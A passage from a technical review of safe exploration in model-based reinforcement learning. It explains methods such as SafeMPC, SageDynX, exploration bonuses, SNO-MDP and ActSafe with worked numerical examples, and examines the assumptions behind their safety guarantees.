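| 10 steps | 10.4% | 0% | 164 | 661 |
| 15 steps | 18.7% | 0% | 153 | 163 |

The cost measures the squared distance from the goal and includes only successful runs. At 15 steps, SafeMPC avoided every failure at a small loss of performance. At 5 steps, its agent may hardly have moved, since a cart that stayed at its starting point would have a cost of about 1,080. (This assumes that the reported costs omit a factor of 0.1 in the paper's formula. With that factor, standing still would beat every result in the table.)

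With no failures in 48 runs, the failure probability could still be as high as 6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Koller and colleagues also set the confidence multiplier to 2, which is smaller than their theory requires. They designed the backup controller from the true system's equations, which gave the agent a better starting point than its own model could have.

### Learning a larger safe region

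In 2017 Berkenkamp and colleagues showed how an agent could enlarge a small safe region by itself. They used a *Lyapunov function* v, which is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else. A mechanical system's energy is a natural candidate. If the policy reduces v at every step from any state in the region where v(x) ≤ c, the system never leaves that region and eventually reaches the target. Bastani's test only required that v not increase, so it doesn't show that the system reaches the target.

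Since the dynamics are uncertain, the agent checks the worst plausible value of v after the next step. It can't check infinitely many states, so it checks a grid and adds a margin for the states in between. Every grid state in the region must satisfy

v(μ) + L_v βσ < v(x) − L_Δ τ

where μ is the predicted next state, βσ bounds the prediction error, L_v limits how quickly v changes, and τ is the largest distance from any state to the grid. The constant L_Δ limits how quickly the decrease in v can vary between grid points.

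For example, suppose v is 4.0 at some grid state, its predicted value at the next step is 3.2, and the grid margin is 0.2. The state passes if the worst-case next value is below 4.0 − 0.2 = 3.8. If the model's uncertainty adds 0.5 to the prediction, the worst case is 3.7 and the state passes. If it adds 0.7, the worst case is 3.9, so the state fails and limits the size of the certified region, even if the policy is safe there. More data could reduce the uncertainty enough for the state to pass.

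The agent repeats four steps:

1. Improve the policy using the current model.
2. Find the largest c for which every grid state with v(x) ≤ c passes the test.
3. Among all states in this region and actions that would certainly keep the system inside it, choose the pair for which the model is least certain about v after the next step.
4. Use the current policy to drive to that state, take the action and update the model.

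The exploratory action may increase v, and the policy might never choose it. It is still safe because the system stays in the region from which the policy can bring it back to the target.

Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, after a finite number of measurements, an idealised version of their method explores at least as much as an agent that knows v after each step to a chosen accuracy throughout its safe set. The proof assumes that the agent can reach every state in the region. The safety argument still applies to the version they ran, but the exploration guarantee does not.

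They tested it on a simulated pendulum with a neural-network policy. The initial model underestimated the pendulum's mass and ignored friction, so the initial policy was stable only in a small region. After 50 measurements, the certified region was much larger and still inside the true one, and the pendulum had never fallen. The learned policy controlled the pendulum much better than the initial one. Here too, the confidence multiplier was 2, so the error bounds applied to each state separately and not to the whole region at once.

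The main limitation is the size of the grid. With 100 values per coordinate, a pendulum needs 10,000 grid points and a cart with a pole needs 100 million. But the calculation doesn't have to finish between two control decisions, because the agent can keep using the last certified policy in the meantime.

### Learning without resets

Many learning methods return the system to a starting state after every episode, but a drone in flight can't always do this. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, present SageDynX, an algorithm that learns from a single continuous run. It distinguishes two sets of policies:

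- A policy is in the *pessimistic set* if it satisfies the constraints and ends in the safe set under all plausible dynamics.
- A policy is in the *optimistic set* if it does so, with a small margin, under at least one plausible dynamics model.

When the car is 75 metres from an obstacle, a plan to brake after one second leaves 55 metres for stopping, which is enough at any plausible friction. A plan to brake after two seconds leaves 35 metres, which is enough only if the deceleration is at least 5.7 m/s². If we ignore the margin, this plan is in the optimistic set but not the pessimistic one. A plan to brake after three seconds leaves 15 metres, but the car needs at least 25 to stop, so this plan is in neither set.

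The agent runs only policies from the pessimistic set, but it plans optimistically to collect information. It looks for a safe policy that would lead to an uncertain state under at least one plausible model. The true dynamics may differ from that model, so the agent may never reach the state. It still learns something, because it either stays close enough to the planned run to pass near the uncertain state or deviates widely, which shows that the model was inaccurate somewhere along the way.

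The planned uncertainty has to be larger than the uncertainty that the agent is sure to encounter. If it is to find a point with uncertainty of at least ε_c, it must plan to visit one with at least

ε_d = ε_c + L_w (ε_c + η) × Σ (L + L_w)^k

where the sum runs from k = 0 to H − 1 for a horizon of H steps, η bounds the noise, L limits how fast two runs can separate, and L_w limits how fast the uncertainty changes from place to place. With L = 1.3, L_w = 0.2 and no noise, ε_d is 24 times ε_c for a horizon of 10 steps and 1,331 times for 20. As Prajapat and colleagues acknowledge, the bound grows exponentially with the horizon when L is greater than 1.

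After each model update, SageDynX compares the highest reward that any optimistic policy could earn with a lower bound on what a pessimistic policy would earn. If the two are close enough, no plausible alternative can be much better, so the agent stops exploring, even if it hasn't learned the dynamics everywhere. Otherwise it collects more data and plans again from its current state. The agent always has a safe way back but needs to use it only if it can find nothing informative from where it is.

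### What the guarantee covers

With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent satisfies the constraints throughout the run and stops exploring after a limited number of model updates. The final policy's expected reward over the planning horizon is then close to that of the best safe policy the agent could have discovered without first trying unsafe ones.

The maximum number of updates is the largest n for which

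n / (β_n γ_n) ≤ C / ε_c²

where γ_n is again the maximum information gain, β_n sets the width of the confidence bounds and C depends on the horizon and the noise. Because ε_c is squared, the factor of 24 in the example makes the limit at least 560 times as large as it would be if ε_c could equal ε_d.

Prajapat and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the number of measurements any algorithm needs. For a common smooth kernel, both this limit and SageDynX's upper limit grow as 1/ε² times a power of ln(1/ε), where ε is the allowed error. With six state coordinates, the power is 12 in SageDynX's limit and 3 in the lower limit. At ε = 0.01, these logarithmic factors are about 91 million and 98, so SageDynX may be far from optimal.

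The guarantee also requires the designers to know bounds on the noise and on the norm of each part of the dynamics, and to supply an initial safe set in which the agent can travel between any two states within a fixed time. For the reward guarantee, the agent must already know the dynamics inside this set accurately.

In the experiments, a simulated drone had to follow a heart-shaped path despite aerodynamic disturbances, and a simulated car had to follow a race track. Both tasks restricted where the vehicle could go. Prajapat and colleagues compared SageDynX with an agent that never updated its model and one that explored before pursuing the task. They measured regret as the distance between an agent's position and that of an agent that knew the dynamics exactly.

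Over ten random seeds, SageDynX had about a tenth of the regret of either alternative on both tasks. The two-stage agent explored without trying to follow the path for its first 500 steps with the drone and its first 1,000 with the car. Much of the difference therefore comes from separating exploration from the task, which SageDynX is designed to avoid.

### Planning compared with a fixed backup

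The review *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes model predictive shielding as a version of the predictive filter that simulates one fixed policy instead of searching for a plan. A fixed backup can protect the agent only in states from which that policy works, whereas a planner given a small terminal set around a resting position can find a way back to it from much further away.

| Method | What the designers supply | Main calculation |
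|---|---|---|
| Fixed backup | A backup policy, an invariant set and a model of the dynamics | Simulation of the backup policy at every step |
| SafeMPC | A small safe region with a controller, an approximate model and error bounds | A search for a safe plan at every step |
| Berkenkamp and colleagues | A locally safe policy, a Lyapunov function and error bounds | A check of the whole grid after each policy update |
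| SageDynX | A safe set, error bounds and a noise bound | A search for a safe plan, plus optimistic and pessimistic searches after each model update |

For linear dynamics with linear constraints, the filter's search is a quadratic programme, which standard software solves reliably. For nonlinear dynamics, the problem can have many local solutions, and the software may miss a valid plan. The agent then has to follow its old plan, which is safe but may interrupt the task.

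Even so, the search can be fast enough for real-time control. On a laptop with a graphics processor, SageDynX computed each control sequence for the four-dimensional car model in 32 milliseconds on average. Koller and colleagues limited their Gaussian process to 150 data points because predicting the uncertainty along each candidate plan took most of the computing time.

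## Exploration bonuses and the growth of the safe set

A shield or a safe planner rules out dangerous actions, but it gives the agent no reason to choose the informative ones among the rest. Exact Bayesian planning would supply that reason by calculating what an observation is worth, but it takes too much computation for most problems. A cheaper substitute is an *exploration bonus* b(s, a), an extra reward for actions whose results the agent can't yet predict well. The agent plans as if each action earned

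r(s, a) + b(s, a)

and the bonus shrinks as data come in.

### Bonuses that count visits

Let n(s, a) be the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s. R-MAX gives an action the highest possible value until the agent has tried it m times, and then relies on the estimated reward r̂ and dynamics p̂:

Q(s, a) = r_max / (1 − γ) if n(s, a) < m

Q(s, a) = r̂(s, a) + γ Σ p̂(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′) otherwise

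This is an all-or-nothing bonus. Rao and Whiteson complain that R-MAX performs poorly in practice because its early exploration in each state is random.

Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, use a bonus that falls gradually. Their algorithm is called MBIE-EB, for "model-based interval estimation with exploration bonus", and it adds

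b(s, a) = β / √n(s, a)

where β sets the strength of the bonus. Qian, Fruit and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration Bonus for Regret Minimization in Undiscounted Discrete and Continuous Markov Decision Processes*, explain that β has to be in proportion to r_max / (1 − γ), because an error about where an action leads can affect all later rewards. With γ = 0.99, that is 100 times the largest single reward.

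Kolter and Ng (2009), in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, propose the *Bayesian exploration bonus*, which falls faster:

b(s, a) = β / (1 + n(s, a))

Here n also includes the prior counts of the agent's Dirichlet belief. The table leaves these out and uses β = 1 and m = 50.

| Visits | R-MAX | MBIE-EB | Bayesian exploration bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Highest possible value | 1.00 | 0.50 |
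| 9 | Highest possible value | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| 99 | No bonus | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The error of an average over n observations typically shrinks as 1/√n, so MBIE-EB's bonus covers the error that may remain in the estimate. Kolter and Ng's bonus covers only the effect of one more observation. With a total count of 99, for example, the next observation can change each predicted probability by at most 1 percentage point. Their bonus can also be tiny when the agent knows nothing about an action. A prior with a count of 1 for each of 1,000 squares gives a bonus of 0.001 before the first visit.

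The slower decay of MBIE-EB's bonus protects the agent against bad luck. Suppose a gamble gives 1 point with probability 0.55, which the agent doesn't know, and the alternative is a certain 0.5 points. The gamble wins three of its first eight rounds, an average of 0.375. The Bayesian exploration bonus raises this to 0.49, so the agent switches to the certain reward and never tries the gamble again, because the certain reward gives it no new information about the gamble. MBIE-EB's bonus raises the average to 0.73, so the agent keeps gambling. Kolter and Ng prove that every bonus that decays faster than 1/√n has this weakness. For any value of β, there is an environment in which the agent has a more than 15 per cent chance of falling short of the best policy on an unlimited number of steps.

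In return, the agent wastes less time on exploration when the bonus decays faster. Kolter and Ng show that their agent performs nearly as well as an exact Bayesian planner on all but a limited number of steps. If we ignore constants and logarithms, their limit is smaller than the standard one for algorithms like R-MAX by a factor of |S|/ε, where |S| is the number of states and ε is the largest loss that still counts as near-optimal. For 100 states and ε = 0.1, the factor is 1,000. But their limit compares the agent with the exact Bayesian planner, which may itself give up on the gamble, whereas the standard limit compares the agent with the best policy for the true environment.

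The proof also requires a much larger β than the table uses. For a planning horizon of H steps and rewards of at most 1, the proof uses β = 2H². With H = 10, the bonus after 99 visits is still 2, twice the largest reward.

Strehl, Li and Littman (2012) made R-MAX and MBIE much faster, with little loss in their guarantees, by not computing a complete new plan at every step.

### Bonuses for model uncertainty

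An agent in a continuous system can't count visits directly. As Qian and colleagues describe, some deep learning methods estimate the count by grouping similar states together, and tune β separately for each task. An agent with a probabilistic model can use the model's own uncertainty instead:

b(s, a) = ‖σ(s, a)‖

where σ(s, a) contains the standard deviation of the prediction for each coordinate of the next state. With an ensemble, the disagreement between the networks replaces σ.

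After the rover measures the sideways push at one point on the hillside, this bonus is 0.10 at that point and 1.00 three metres away. The bonus at the measured point falls to 0.033 after 9 measurements and 0.010 after 99, so at a single point it shrinks at the same rate as MBIE-EB's bonus. Unlike a count-based bonus, it also falls at nearby points that the rover has never visited.

The bonus must cover only epistemic uncertainty. If it also rewarded randomness, the rover might go back to the same sandy slope for ever.

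### Why the bonus may be highest at a cliff

Suppose the rover has explored the middle of a plateau but not its rim, which may be a cliff. The bonus is close to zero in the middle and highest at the rim. It stays high there as long as the rover stays away and collects no data about the rim. As the rest of the plateau becomes familiar, the bonus elsewhere shrinks and the rim becomes more attractive. A penalty for falling helps only if the model predicts the fall, and the model is least reliable at the rim, where the bonus is highest.

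The guarantees for MBIE-EB and similar algorithms don't prevent this. They limit the number of steps on which the agent's policy is much worse than the best policy *from its current state*. By this standard, a rover that drives into a crater makes a mistake only on the way in, because no policy could do better from the bottom. Strehl and Littman explain that researchers don't compare the agent with the best policy from its starting state because early mistakes are inevitable in an unknown environment, and with discounting the agent can never make up for them.

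*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) tested an exploration bonus without enforcing safety constraints. It used OPAX, an algorithm that explores wherever its model is uncertain, on a simulated pendulum and a cart-pole. OPAX explored both systems widely but broke the safety constraints.

### A corridor with no reward

An agent could collect the exploration bonus only in states it has already proved safe. The bonus then wouldn't draw it into unsafe states, but the agent may miss the best policy if that policy passes through states it hasn't proved safe.

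Suppose a rover earns 1 point a day at home and could earn 3 a day in a valley at the end of a corridor. From each square the rover can measure the safety of the next one, and it may enter a square only after proving it safe. Satellite images have already shown nothing of interest in the corridor.

| Square | Points per day | Proved safe at the start? | What a measurement there can prove safe |
|---|---|---|---|
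| Home | 1 | Yes | Nothing new |
| Corridor, first square | 0 | Yes | Second square |
| Corridor, second square | 0 | No | Third square |
| Corridor, third square | 0 | No | Valley |
| Valley | 3 | No | Nothing new |

A rover that maximises reward within its safe set stays at home and earns 100 points in 100 days. Optimism about unknown rewards doesn't change this, because the rover already knows that the only other square it may enter gives no reward. A bonus of 0.5 for unfamiliar ground doesn't help either, because staying at home still earns more.

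If the rover crosses the corridor, it earns nothing for three days and then 3 points a day for 97 days, a total of 291. If the valley turns out to be unsafe, the rover can be home again on the sixth day and will have lost only 5 points.

The example separates two reasons to explore: to find options that might give more reward, and to *expand the safe set* by collecting data that could prove more states or policies safe, even where the agent gets no reward. As and colleagues point out that methods based on optimism about reward address only the first. A safety filter added to an ordinary learner has the same problem, and they argue that it can lead to arbitrarily bad exploration.

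### Expanding first, then maximising reward

Wachi and Sui's algorithm, SNO-MDP, does the two kinds of exploration one after the other. It is for the same kind of problem as SafeMDP, but the agent also has to learn the reward, so it uses one Gaussian process for safety and another for reward.

In the first stage, the agent chooses where to measure in the same way as SafeMDP. It ignores reward when choosing, so it would drive through the corridor. In the second stage, the safe set is fixed, and the agent maximises the optimistic reward

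U(s) = μ_r(s) + √α σ_r(s)

where μ_r and σ_r are the mean and standard deviation of its belief about the reward. The second term is an uncertainty bonus. The agent can now collect it without risk, provided that the safe set is correct, and ordinary planning is enough because safety is no longer in question.

If the assumptions hold, the agent stays safe with high probability in both stages. It also earns nearly the best reward possible within the region it could safely discover, except during a limited number of steps. This limit also grows with the time the agent needs to travel between distant states, because it applies to steps, whereas SafeMDP's limit applies to measurements.

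### When to stop expanding

The first stage can take a long time, and much of what it proves safe may be useless. Wachi and Sui therefore add a test that can end it early. The agent repeatedly solves an imaginary problem with three rules:

- It may enter any state that could still turn out to be safe.
- States already proved safe earn the lowest plausible reward.
- All other states it may enter earn the highest plausible reward.

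These rules favour leaving the safe set. If the best policy under them still never leaves it, expanding the set further is pointless, and the second stage begins.

Suppose γ = 0.9 and the rover's home earns at least 0.9 points a day, so going home from the first corridor square is worth at least 9. If the valley earns at most u points a day, driving on is worth at most 0.9² × 10u = 8.1u. With u = 3.5, this bound is 28.4, which is above 9, so the rover keeps expanding the safe set. If the rover could lower u to 1.1, the bound would fall to 8.9 and it would stop.

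This test can still prolong the expansion because of states that are almost certainly unsafe. A more practical version weights each move by the probability that the next state is safe and assigns unsafe states a value of zero. Wachi and Sui acknowledge that this version does not guarantee near-optimal reward.

In the corridor example, the practical test can stop the expansion too early. Suppose the two unproved corridor squares and the valley each have an independent probability of 0.8 of being safe. The probability that all three are safe is then about 0.51, so with u = 3.5 driving on is worth about 14.5, still more than 9. But the practical test makes the same error as the average-model planner by applying the valley's 20 per cent risk again on every day that the rover spends there. This lowers the calculated value of driving on to 5.2, so the test stops the expansion.

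Wachi and Sui compared the versions on a 40-by-30 grid map of real Martian terrain and counted slopes above 25 degrees as unsafe. They generated the reward as a random smooth function. An agent that knew both reward and safety from the start would score 1.

| Method | Reward |
|---|---|
| SNO-MDP with the practical test | 0.81 |
| SNO-MDP with the original test | 0.78 |
| An earlier method that pursues reward while expanding | 0.59 |
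| SNO-MDP without early stopping | 0.49 |
| SafeMDP, which only expands | 0.34 |

No method took an unsafe action. Without early stopping, expanding the safe set first did worse than the earlier method that pursued reward from the start. The confidence limits were as narrow as in the SafeMDP experiment, so the theoretical guarantee doesn't cover these results either.

### ActSafe: expanding a set of policies

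ActSafe, the algorithm of As and colleagues, works with a safe set of policies rather than states, because the agent can't add states one at a time when the dynamics are unknown and the states are continuous. A policy is safe if its expected total cost per episode is within a budget d. The designers must supply at least one safe policy to start with.

Let P(π) be the highest expected cost of policy π under any plausible dynamics. A new policy π joins the safe set if the set already contains a policy π′ for which

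P(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d

where D(π, π′) limits how much the costs of the two policies can differ, given how differently they act. Suppose the budget is 25, P(π′) = 20 and D = 6. The new policy doesn't qualify, because its cost could be 26. If further data reduce P(π′) to 18, the limit falls to 24 and the policy joins the set. The agent can therefore expand the set by learning more about policies that it may already use.

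For a fixed number of episodes, ActSafe ignores the task reward completely. Before each episode it chooses the safe policy π and the plausible dynamics f that maximise the expected total bonus

E[ Σ ‖σ(s_t, π(s_t))‖ ]

During exploration, the algorithm is optimistic about what it can learn and plans with the plausible dynamics that would lead it to the most unfamiliar states. It is pessimistic about cost, so every policy in the safe set must stay within budget under the worst plausible dynamics. After exploration, it maximises the task reward under the same pessimistic constraint.

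SafeMDP and SNO-MDP choose measurements that could prove a particular new state safe. ActSafe instead reduces uncertainty across the whole safe set, including in places where the data may not add any new policies to it.

### What ActSafe guarantees

With probability at least 1 − δ, every episode's policy has an expected cost within the budget. After enough episodes, the reward is also within ε of the best reward the agent could have reached in H rounds of expansion, even if it had known the dynamics to a matching accuracy.

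The proof assumes that the true dynamics have a bounded norm for a known kernel, that dynamics and cost change gradually, and that the noise is Gaussian and independent from step to step. The agent must also know the reward and cost functions, so only the dynamics are uncertain.

The theorem requires far too many exploratory episodes to be practical. The number grows at least in proportion to (H + 1)T⁶/ε², where T is the number of steps per episode. Doubling the length of an episode therefore requires at least 64 times as many episodes. For T = 1,000, the T⁶ factor alone is 10¹⁸.

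The expansion rule is also extremely conservative. Suppose each step has a safety cost of at most 1, an episode has 1,000 steps, and a known policy's total cost is 5 below the budget. By the formula for D, a new policy qualifies only if its different actions shift the next state by an average of at most about 5 millionths of the noise's standard deviation.

As and colleagues therefore use a simpler rule that accepts any policy whose own worst-case cost is within the budget. The rule is still safe if the plausible set contains the true dynamics, and a policy no longer has to resemble one already in the safe set.

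### From a pendulum to camera images

In the experiments with Gaussian processes, ActSafe explored a pendulum and a cart-pole for ten episodes. It incurred no cost, while OPAX and a version of ActSafe that planned with only the mean prediction were unsafe. As and colleagues then used the learned models to plan a swing-up task that the agents had not practised, and ActSafe earned less reward than the two unsafe methods.

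For robots that learn from camera images, they replaced the Gaussian process by an ensemble of world models and used the barrier optimiser from CERL. They also replaced the search for the worst plausible model by a penalty on uncertainty, and maximised or limited totals of

c(s, a) + λ‖σ(s, a)‖

as the pessimistic cost. The designers have to tune λ, so this version has no proof of safety.

The main tests used Safety Gym's point robot, with the same cost budget as the tests of LAMBDA. Every method began with 200,000 steps, or 200 episodes, with no penalty for unsafe behaviour. After this warm-up, ActSafe exceeded the budget much less than LAMBDA, Constrained Policy Optimization and a more recent world-model method, and earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA. The result is evidence of safety only after a period of supervised data collection.

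For ActSafe, As and colleagues also tested the optimiser separately, which they had not done for CERL. When they replaced ActSafe's optimiser with LAMBDA's and kept the initial data the same, it did not stay within the budget throughout learning. Much of ActSafe's safety with images therefore seems to come from the barrier.

ActSafe's bonus was tested in three Safety Gym tasks with rewards made harder to find. In one, the robot earned a point only when it was almost touching the right button. ActSafe did much better in all three than a version that pursued only the task reward, and exceeded the budget just once. These tests show that the bonus helps the agent find distant rewards, but it may not have needed to enlarge the safe set to do so, because even an agent without any safety constraint can fail to come across such rewards.

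ActSafe and OPAX were also compared on a cart-pole task from the RWRL suite, with a rare reward and a limit on the cart's position. ActSafe learned the task after 1 million steps of exploration, while OPAX needed 1.25 million, even though it was free to go anywhere. As and colleagues explain that ActSafe had a smaller region to explore and so found the reward sooner. The safety constraint helped here by excluding places that the task didn't need, whereas on Mars it had helped by keeping the rover out of traps. This advantage depends on the reward being inside the safe region.

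### The price of expanding first

An agent that expands first gives up reward while it does so. If the expansion takes k days without reward and raises the daily reward from a to b, it pays off only after more than

kb / (b − a)

days in total. For the corridor, this is 4.5 days. If 100 days of expansion raised the reward only from 1 to 1.1, it would take 1,100 days. The agent doesn't know b in advance, and ActSafe has no early-stopping test, so its designers have to choose the length of the exploratory phase themselves.

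Expanding the safe set first makes the most sense when the agent will work for a long time afterwards. A rover gives up a limited number of points to cross the corridor, but it loses 2 points every day if it never crosses. A model learned without regard to reward can also be used for several tasks, as the swing-up experiment illustrates. The approach suits a robot that has a separate learning period better than a power plant, which has to produce electricity while it learns.

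## The premises of a safety guarantee

SafeMPC, SOOPER, ActSafe and the Gaussian process shield work in different ways, but the arguments for their safety have much the same form:

1. The true dynamics lie in the plausible set.
2. The designers know a safe policy at the start.
3. The backup policy takes over while it still works.
4. The cost function, or the list of forbidden states, measures the harm that matters.

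Therefore, exploration is safe with high probability.

ActSafe runs each policy for a whole episode, so it has no handover and doesn't need the third premise. The others need all four. The "high probability" in a guarantee allows for bad luck, such as a series of misleading measurements, but not for a false premise. If designers are 95 per cent sure of each premise and their doubts are independent, they should be 81 per cent sure that all four are true.

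### A wrong kernel or norm bound

Most proofs establish the first premise by assuming that the designers know the kernel and a bound B on the norm of the dynamics. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) considers it mostly harmless to assume that the norm is finite, but calls the need for a known bound a severe limitation. Unlike a robot's mass or top speed, B is not a physical quantity that an engineer can look up.

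Several studies have tested what happens when these assumptions fail, mostly with SafeOpt. This algorithm tunes a system by trial and error, trying only settings that are safe according to its Gaussian process bounds. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) ran it with a confidence multiplier of 2, the value that both Koller and colleagues and Berkenkamp and colleagues used in their pendulum experiments. Of 10,000 runs, 2,862 violated the safety constraint, under conditions that the paper calls relatively benign.

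The kernel can also be wrong. *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (2021) generated functions with a length scale of 0.2 and fitted them with a length scale of 0.5, and the true function left the plausible set. Overestimating the length scale could also endanger the rover on the hillside. With a length scale of 1 metre, two measurements half a metre apart limited the sideways push between them to 1.34 centimetres. If the correct length scale is 0.4 metres, the same formula gives a limit of 2.6 centimetres, more than the 1.5 centimetres the rover can tolerate.

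This kind of failure is easy to miss in simulation. When the 2021 paper built its test functions in the standard way, by adding up copies of the kernel, the bounds failed no more often than they should. They failed too often only when it built the functions differently.

The best reply is to estimate the uncertain quantities from data. Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2021), in *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*, compute a confidence region for the kernel's settings, such as its length scale, and derive an error bound from the whole region. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) estimates the norm from data. A curve fitted to the data tends to have a smaller norm than the true function, which would make a simple estimate unsafe, so the paper deliberately overestimates the norm and proves that the resulting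 algorithm is safe. These methods still need some assumption about the function, because no finite set of measurements can rule out a narrow ridge between two of them.

*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) controls the share of unsafe trials instead of trying to prevent them all. In one test with a wrong kernel, SafeOpt violated its safety requirement even though it had a suitable norm bound. The paper's method had a target violation rate of 30 per cent, which permits 15 unsafe trials out of 50. That may be acceptable for light contacts but not for crashes.

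Ensembles need no norm bound, but they can be overconfident. Singh's ensemble for a walking robot was overconfident, while Wendl and colleagues found theirs reliable in practice, so designers would have to check each new system separately.

### When the system changes

The theory behind SOOPER requires the dynamics to stay the same, because its plausible set contains only models that agree with the bounds from every episode so far. Worn brakes, aging batteries and wet roads can all change the dynamics.

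Suppose the braking car has narrowed its range of possible decelerations to between 5.5 and 6.5 metres per second squared, and rain then reduces the true value to 4. At 14 metres per second, its calculated stopping distance is at most 17.8 metres, but it needs 24.5. Measurements near 4 would rule out every model the car still considered plausible, which would reveal the change. But the car might get those measurements only once it is braking, too late to stop in time.

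Designers can account for drift by assuming a limit on how fast the system changes. If the deceleration can change by at most 0.1 per minute, the range of 5.5–6.5 becomes 4.5–7.5 after ten minutes without new data. The car remains safe, but it has to keep testing its brakes to retain the benefit of what it has learned. A sudden failure, such as a burst tyre, would exceed any such limit.

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER with a wrong initial model. They trained its backup policies, which they call prior policies, under altered dynamics in five simulated tasks, then continued learning under the true dynamics, and SOOPER stayed within its budget in all five. The true dynamics didn't change during learning, though, so these tests provide little evidence about how SOOPER would handle changes such as brake wear or sudden rain.

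### Why some prior knowledge is unavoidable

Vignola and colleagues call safe exploration without prior knowledge ill-posed, because nobody can certify any policy as safe without assumptions about the dynamics. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which.

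In a second possible world, the effects of the two actions are swapped. An agent that chooses the first action with probability p goes to Hell with probability 1 − p in one world and p in the other, so in at least one of them this probability is at least 1/2. Allowing the agent to wait doesn't help if it learns nothing by waiting.

The designers therefore have to supply some prior knowledge, and methods differ in how much they require. Vignola and colleagues assume that at least one policy keeps expected cost below the budget by some margin under every initially plausible model. If the designers' simulator is poor, the set of initially plausible models has to be large, and there may be no such policy. For example, if the braking car might have no brakes, it can't safely start moving towards an obstacle.

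SOOPER's assumption is more demanding. Its prior policy must stay within the budget from the usual starting states, and the policy's expected future cost under the true dynamics must be no higher than the optimal policy's *from every state*. Designers can't check the second condition directly, because they know neither the true dynamics nor the optimal policy.

A cautious policy can easily fail this condition. Suppose the prior policy drives slowly and brakes fully in an emergency. If the car is travelling at 20 metres per second and is 40 metres from an obstacle, braking may lead to a crash, while the optimal policy steers round the obstacle and incurs no cost. The prior policy would never get into this situation by itself, but the condition covers all states.

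The car would probably still be safe. SOOPER lets the learned policy act only if the cost so far, plus a pessimistic estimate of the prior policy's future cost, is below the budget. It would therefore switch to the prior policy before the car came too close to stop, but the car could never learn to drive past the obstacle at speed. The safety theorem formally requires the condition in every state, but the proof outline suggests that it matters mainly for the reward guarantee.

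One defence of the second premise is that a mediocre policy is often easy to obtain. Wendl and colleagues got theirs from inaccurate simulators or from existing data, which in one case consisted of 2 million recorded steps. But someone has to collect such data, and unsafe collection only moves the damage earlier.

### Handing over in time

Even a good backup fails if it takes over too late. In the first second of the braking example, the car maintains its speed because this will leave it 55 metres to stop, and it needs at most 50. If the brakes respond 0.3 seconds late, the car travels another 6 metres before braking and may hit the obstacle. A sensor that overestimates the distance by 6 metres has the same effect.

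With a delay, the next state depends on earlier actions as well as the present one, which violates the Markov assumption. Designers can restore the assumption by including in the state any actions that have not yet taken effect. For two controls and a delay of three steps, this adds six coordinates for the agent to learn about. Wendl and colleagues' race car stayed within its limit despite delays in both its controls and its position measurements, so small delays do not always make exploration unsafe.

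Goodall and Belardinelli assume that the designers know the variance of the sensor noise. Suppose this noise is the only uncertainty and the shield keeps the car 4.26 standard deviations from a boundary, for a failure probability of 0.00001. If the noise is really twice as large, the margin is only 2.13 standard deviations and the probability rises to 0.017. Designers can measure a sensor's noise in a workshop without putting the robot at risk, but this doesn't protect against a sensor that fails during the run.

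Rare events are harder to deal with. Suppose a strong gust hits a drone once in 10,000 steps on average. There is a 90 per cent chance that 1,000 steps of training data contain no strong gusts, but a mission of 100,000 steps will include about ten. An ensemble trained only in calm weather may give no warning.

Wendl et al. and Vignola et al. assume Gaussian noise, under which extreme gusts are practically impossible. Both say they can extend their theory to *sub-Gaussian* noise, but this still excludes distributions with heavier tails than a normal distribution. Goodall and Belardinelli assume a known limit on disturbances. Designers can enforce such a limit by keeping the drone on the ground in high winds, but a higher limit leaves a smaller safe set.

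Greater caution can also compensate for some errors, but the theory may demand too much of it. To estimate the prior policy's future cost, SOOPER uses the same kind of uncertainty penalty as ActSafe does with camera images, λ‖σ(s, a)‖ per step. Its safety theorem requires

λ = C × γ / (1 − γ) × (1 + √d) × β / σ_noise

where C is the larger of the maximum cost per step and the maximum kernel value, d is the number of state coordinates and β is the confidence multiplier. With C = 1, γ = 0.99, d = 4, β = 2 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, λ is 5,940. An uncertainty of only 0.001 at every step would then add 594 to the estimated total, although the highest possible discounted cost is 100. The agent would always follow the prior policy, so under these conditions a useful λ would have to be smaller than the theorem requires.

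### Harms that the cost leaves out

The fourth premise fails if the designers leave a harm out of the cost function. Suppose a rover's cost function counts collisions with instruments but not tyre tracks across ground that scientists want to keep untouched. The rover will cross that ground whenever this saves time, and its recorded cost will be zero. More data about the dynamics won't change this, and neither will requiring the rover to keep a way back to a safe place.

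SOOPER's theory assumes the cost function is known, but the practical version learns it from data. A network trained only on runs without collisions may predict a cost of zero everywhere, including at an obstacle. The penalty in SOOPER's theorem covers only uncertainty about the dynamics, so it doesn't correct for this error.

The best remedy is to measure something that gives a warning before harm occurs. A rover can learn about slopes of 25 degrees by measuring slopes of 20, but it can't learn much about crashes from a sensor that reports only whether it has crashed. For future work, Plaut and colleagues suggest learning from bad but survivable experiences, as people do when they become more careful with food after food poisoning.

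### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, try to avoid harms that nobody has defined. Their agent can let a mentor, either a human or a trusted policy, choose an action on its behalf. At each step it does the following:

1. Rank the possible worlds by their probability, given everything observed so far, and keep the most probable ones until their total probability exceeds β.
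2. Find the policy with the highest worst-case reward among these worlds.
3. Draw one world and one model of the mentor's behaviour from its beliefs, and calculate how well that mentor would do in that world.
4. Defer to the mentor if this value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, or if the worst-case value is zero. Otherwise, follow the policy from step 2.

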